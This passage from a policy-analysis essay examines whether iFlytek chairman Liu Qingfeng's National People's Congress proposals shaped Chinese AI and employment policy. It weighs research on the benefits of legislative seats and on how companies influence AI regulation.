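- the government should steer resources for innovation towards areas with high potential to create jobs
- AI should go into jobs that are dangerous or short of workers
- China should develop new forms of work based on AI agents.

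Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* notes that the 2025 opinions also called for more AI skills training and better assessment of the risks to employment. The drafters of the 2026 document were evidently expanding an existing government text.

A close match between a proposal and a later policy can be misleading evidence of influence. At the 2026 session, another deputy, Ma Yide, asked for a system to assess how uses of AI affect employment, and seven months later the General Office told officials to set up almost exactly that. Ma's proposal matches later policy more closely than Liu's do, but he was asking the government to carry out its own policy in more detail. The Communist Party's Central Committee had already called for better assessments of this kind in October 2025, according to China Policy's *Two Sessions delegate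 proposes AI employment impact assessments*, and the AI Plus opinions had done so two months earlier.

The General Office also went further than Liu by asking officials to be cautious about the scope and pace of AI use in industries that employ many people, and to assess the risk to jobs when they review certain AI projects. Liu's recorded proposals don't ask for slower adoption anywhere, which is unsurprising given that he chairs a company that sells AI. He has concentrated on helping workers once AI is adopted, through training and a safety net.

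An official reply to Liu could show whether any of this reached the drafters, but none on jobs, data or AI legislation appears to be public. Officials would have been due to answer his 2026 suggestion by about the end of September, when the opinions must have been close to complete. The reply to his insurance proposal would be more useful, because if he filed it in 2025, officials should have answered before the ministry announced its own policy.

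## How much influence do business deputies have on AI policy?

Business deputies sometimes get a useful response from a ministry, but research suggests that a seat in the Congress benefits the deputy's company more than it affects policy. Companies influence Chinese AI rules mostly through expert consultation, industry bodies and published research. These findings show what is usual for someone in Liu's position, not what he himself achieved.

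### Robin Li's account

The most direct testimony that executives' proposals inform policy comes from an executive, Robin Li of Baidu, who had been a member of the CPPCC for five years when he talked to reporters before the 2017 two sessions. Zhang (2017), in *2017年两会前瞻*, quotes him as saying that departments answered proposals seriously, sometimes adopting part of a proposal and sometimes explaining their position. Li thought that, on the whole, his proposals had led the departments to improve their work.

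One of Li's two examples was his 2016 proposal to open low-altitude airspace so that more flights would run on time. The civil aviation authority sent him a long, technical reply about what it was doing to improve punctuality, but Li did not say that it had opened any airspace. People in the aviation business were pleased, though, and told him that others would trust the argument more because it came from an outsider.

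The other example is closer to Liu's case. Li had earlier proposed a national AI project called "China Brain". In 2017 he said that, in response to his proposal, the NDRC had asked Baidu to lead a national engineering laboratory for deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. If he was right, an executive's proposal had a concrete result. But a laboratory is much less than a national project, and its link to the proposal rests on Li's word. Baidu was also an obvious choice. It was not the only leading AI company to receive this kind of recognition, since Liu already directed a national engineering laboratory for speech and language by March 2016, according to Boao Forum's *LIU Qingfeng* (2016).

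Li's 2017 proposals also make Liu's look less distinctive. In one, Li asked for a national action plan to bring AI into the whole economy. He wanted each ministry to write policies encouraging its own industries to adopt AI and share more data. He called this "smart + economy" (智能+经济), but it resembles the later AI Plus initiative more closely than Liu's known requests from the same month do. If a 2017 proposal did inspire AI Plus, Li's is at least as good a candidate as Liu's.

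### Echoes and publicity

Sceptics think deputies mostly repeat priorities the leadership has already set. *The Completed Construction of the Xi Jinping System of Governance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts that individual deputies occasionally showed "policy entrepreneurship" in the decades of reform before Xi Jinping, but argues that this has since disappeared or become trivial compared with control from the top. NPC Observer's *FAQs* says it is fair to describe the full NPC as a rubber stamp.

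The annual session also leaves little time for argument. In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Two Sessions, Many Implications*, Rory Truex, a political scientist who studies the NPC, described it as 3,000 people with eight days to get through 100 decisions, which he would not call a forum for debate.

Some of Liu's proposals fit the sceptical view. In 2022 he presented new classroom devices as a way to carry out "double reduction", an existing government policy to cut homework and private tutoring. In 2024 he used the AI Plus slogan on the day the government announced it. An executive can gain from such proposals even if no official acts on them, because the press then presents the company's products as answers to national problems. Robin Li did much the same in 2017, citing Baidu's face recognition in support of a proposal on finding missing children and Baidu's experiments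 in support of another on traffic lights.

However, the description of the NPC as a rubber stamp is mainly about votes. Deputies' suggestions go to ministries, which can adopt useful details without a vote. A deputy who starts from an official priority may still add something, such as a way to fund it. Liu's AGI plan and his proposal for special insurance against job losses from AI both went beyond existing policy, but the government does not appear to have adopted either, which broadly fits the sceptical view.

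### What a seat is worth to a company

An NPC seat may be valuable even if the deputy's proposals achieve nothing. In *The returns to office in a rubber stamp parliament*, Truex (2014) found that more than 500 NPC deputies were chief executives and estimated what membership was worth to their companies.

The main difficulty was that companies with a deputy may already be more successful than others. Truex addressed this with entropy balancing. He weighted the companies without deputies so that the two groups had the same financial characteristics before the NPC term that began in 2008. He then compared the groups from 2008 to 2012, using a statistical model that removes lasting differences between individual companies.

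Truex found that a seat in the National People's Congress gave a deputy's company an extra 1.5 percentage points in stock returns and three to four percentage points in operating profit margin in a given year. The gain came mainly from the reputation of the position, not necessarily from formal influence over policy.

The method can only balance characteristics that appear in the data. If the authorities chose executives whose companies they already meant to favour, those companies would have made some of the gain without the seat. The figures are also averages across many industries and cover a term that ended years before the 2017 AI plan. They can't be applied directly to iFlytek, particularly since Liu was probably a deputy before 2008.

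Yue Hou, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that private entrepreneurs seek seats in China's local legislatures to protect their property, because property rights in China are insecure. Her book *The Private Sector in Public Office* uses interviews, a national survey of entrepreneurs and two national audit experiments, according to *Political Science Professor Yue Hou's New Book on Property Rights in China*, from Penn's Center for the Study of Contemporary China. In an audit experiment, researchers typically send officials requests that differ in one detail and compare the responses.

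In a talk summarised in *Participator Autocracy*, from the same centre, Hou said that 51% of Chinese entrepreneurs reported having faced expropriation by the government. Local officials might confiscate property or force down its value, or several bureaus might carry out surprise inspections that ended in fees and bribes. In *Protection from Predation*, Hou (2019) uses the national survey to test whether being a legislator protects an entrepreneur from expropriation, and compares the cost of running for a seat to an insurance premium. In another chapter, Hou (2019) describes the legislators' formal power as "still largely nominal".

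Hou's work does not measure influence over national technology policy, and the chairman of a large listed company is in a very different position from a factory owner who fears the county inspectors. But the work gives a second reason, besides reputation, why executives might want seats that carry little formal power. Liu's long service and many proposals are therefore weak evidence that the proposals worked. A deputy's reputation may also make officials more willing to listen in private, in which case the seat could affect policy without leaving a trace in the formal replies.

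### How companies influence AI rules

The most detailed research on how China makes AI rules comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes a "policy funnel" with four layers:

- real events, such as a new technology or a public scandal, create a problem for the government
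- Xi's priorities and Communist Party ideology limit the acceptable answers
- scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue over ideas
- ministries and Party bodies write the rules.

Ideas can move back and forth between these layers. Up to 2023, Xi had set the general direction for AI regulation but did not seem to have managed the details the way he had for some other policies. Scholars, companies and officials worked out most of them. The NPC had no part in the recent AI regulations, although it would have to approve a national AI law.

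The lead agency was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It has limited technical and legal expertise in AI, so it relies on outsiders. Sheehan (2024) reports in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that the drafters may consult more than 100 experts on a single regulation and ask some of them to write parts of it. The draft then goes to the CAC's other bureaus, to other ministries, to the public for comment, and back to the ministries. It can change at each stage. For example, when the market regulator joined the CAC in issuing the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the final text gained a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition, most likely at that regulator's request.

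Outsiders have visibly influenced Chinese AI policy. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that the algorithms of food delivery apps were pushing couriers to run red lights and ride against traffic. The article drew on years of work by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. Less than a year later, the CAC's draft rules on algorithms included protections for workers whose pay and schedules are set by software. Advisers who helped with the draft told Sheehan that the article had led to these provisions. None of Liu's proposals is known to have had a comparable effect.

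Companies can also affect the wording of regulations. Chinese officials had been worried about "deepfakes", realistic fake images and recordings made with AI. In May 2020 the research institute of the technology company Tencent published a report that recommended the more neutral term "deep synthesis" (深度合成), which had never appeared in Chinese state media. The CAC used this term in the title of its draft regulation in January 2022. It is unknown how the term reached the CAC, and Tencent may have come to regret it, because the regulation covered far more than the face-swapping videos that had first alarmed officials. Still, a distinctive phrase that started with one company ended up in a national rule, which is not true of any phrase in Liu's case. As far as is known, Tencent promoted the term through a research report, not a proposal to the NPC.

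Sheehan, Truex and Hou do not assess Liu's own influence. Sheehan also deliberately left out national policies that promote the AI industry, and many of Liu's requests concern such policies. The State Council, not the CAC, issued the 2017 AI plan and the opinions on AI Plus, so influence may have taken a different route. However, the drafting of the 2017 plan seems to have followed a similar pattern.

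### Committees, standards and lectures

Some channels involve companies and scientists more closely in drafting policy than a deputy's suggestion does. For example, the CAC used an industry alliance when it began to study deepfakes. In January 2020 a committee of the alliance asked companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes and to add any recommendations. This was apparently the same alliance whose leadership iFlytek had joined in 2017, so the company may have had a direct way to contribute.

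Expert committees are another route to influence, but membership may mean little. The science ministry's AI advisory committee of 2017 included Hu Yu of iFlytek but not Liu. It was meant to advise on major decisions about AI development, but Murphy found press reports of only one later event that the whole committee attended, a work conference in February 2019. The education ministry set up its own group of AI experts in July 2018. CSET's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education* (2018) shows that the engineer Pan Yunhe headed both this group's advisory section and the science ministry's committee. It is unclear whether Liu was a member of the group, and he is not known to have sat on any other state AI advisory committee.

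Companies can influence policy more precisely through technical standards. In December 2024 the industry ministry announced a 41-member committee to write standards on topics including model evaluation, training data, large language models and AI risk. According to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024), the committee's members include staff from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Liu has asked for standards several times as a deputy, but committee members can argue over exactly what a model must do to meet them. It is not clear whether iFlytek has a seat on the committee.

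Scientists sometimes address the NPC Standing Committee in person. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) is a translation of one such lecture. Tan Tieniu, then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, explained the history of AI to the legislators. He argued that earlier slumps in the field had come from unrealistic goals, and that support for innovation should allow for failure. The 2017 AI plan was already in force when he spoke, so his lecture could affect only how officials carried out the plan and what they did next.

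The computer scientist Sun Ninghui gave a similar lecture in 2024 to the body that would pass an AI law. He urged the country to speed up such a law, with rules on disclosure, audits and responsibility for safety. The lecture's full text is in Backer (2024), *Shaping Algorithmic Governance in an Era of "High Quality Development"*. Liu also called for faster AI legislation that year, but by May 2025 the State Council's legislative plan no longer named an AI law. Because Sun had made the same request directly to lawmakers, the law's failure to advance doesn't show that officials ignored Liu in particular.

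### Liu's commercial interest

Several of Liu's requests would help iFlytek sell its products. In 2022 he suggested that the education ministry work with leading companies on standards for new teaching and learning devices. He also wanted money for these devices to be set aside in public budgets and by schools and households. *IFLYTEK Chairman Proposes to Optimize Educational and Medical Services with AI* (Zhang, 2022), which reported the proposals, included a picture of iFlytek's own learning machine.

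iFlytek stood to gain from a larger market. If the ministry had consulted the company on the standards, it could also have argued for requirements that its devices already met. Other requests Liu made that year could also have benefited the company commercially. He wanted public medical insurance to pay for an AI system that would screen young people for depression, and other provinces to copy successful health projects from Anhui, where iFlytek is based.

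Liu's 2025 proposals involved much larger sums. He asked for funding for Chinese AI chips and the models trained on them, and for state-owned enterprises to favour those models. China Daily reported that he expected wide industrial use to create a "data flywheel", in which customers' use of AI produces data that improves the models, which attracts more customers. iFlytek would benefit from both the funding and the purchasing preference if its models were trained on Chinese chips.

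But the reasons for these measures were already public. In his 2024 lecture, Sun told the Standing Committee that China could not buy the most advanced American AI chips, and that Chinese chips were two to three generations behind. He also said that Nvidia, the leading American chip company, had about 20 times as many people developing its main software platform as all Chinese AI chip companies employed in total. Officials had therefore heard about the problem from a scientist a year before Liu proposed his remedy. The American restrictions would also have given them reason to support Chinese chips even without his proposal.

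A commercial motive helps explain why Liu makes a request, but not why the government grants or ignores it. Officials may discount advice from someone who would profit from it, which is why people in aviation valued Robin Li's support. But officials also need information that only companies have, and self-interested advice can still be good. Tencent had an obvious interest in replacing the word "deepfake", yet Sheehan considers its term more neutral and more suitable for AI-generated content in general.

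Showing that Liu had turned iFlytek's interests into policy would require quite specific evidence. A strong sign would be a national standard for classroom devices, issued after his 2022 proposal, that used his wording and closely followed the design of iFlytek's tablet. Too many other companies wanted a general subsidy for Chinese chips for it to be strong evidence of his influence.
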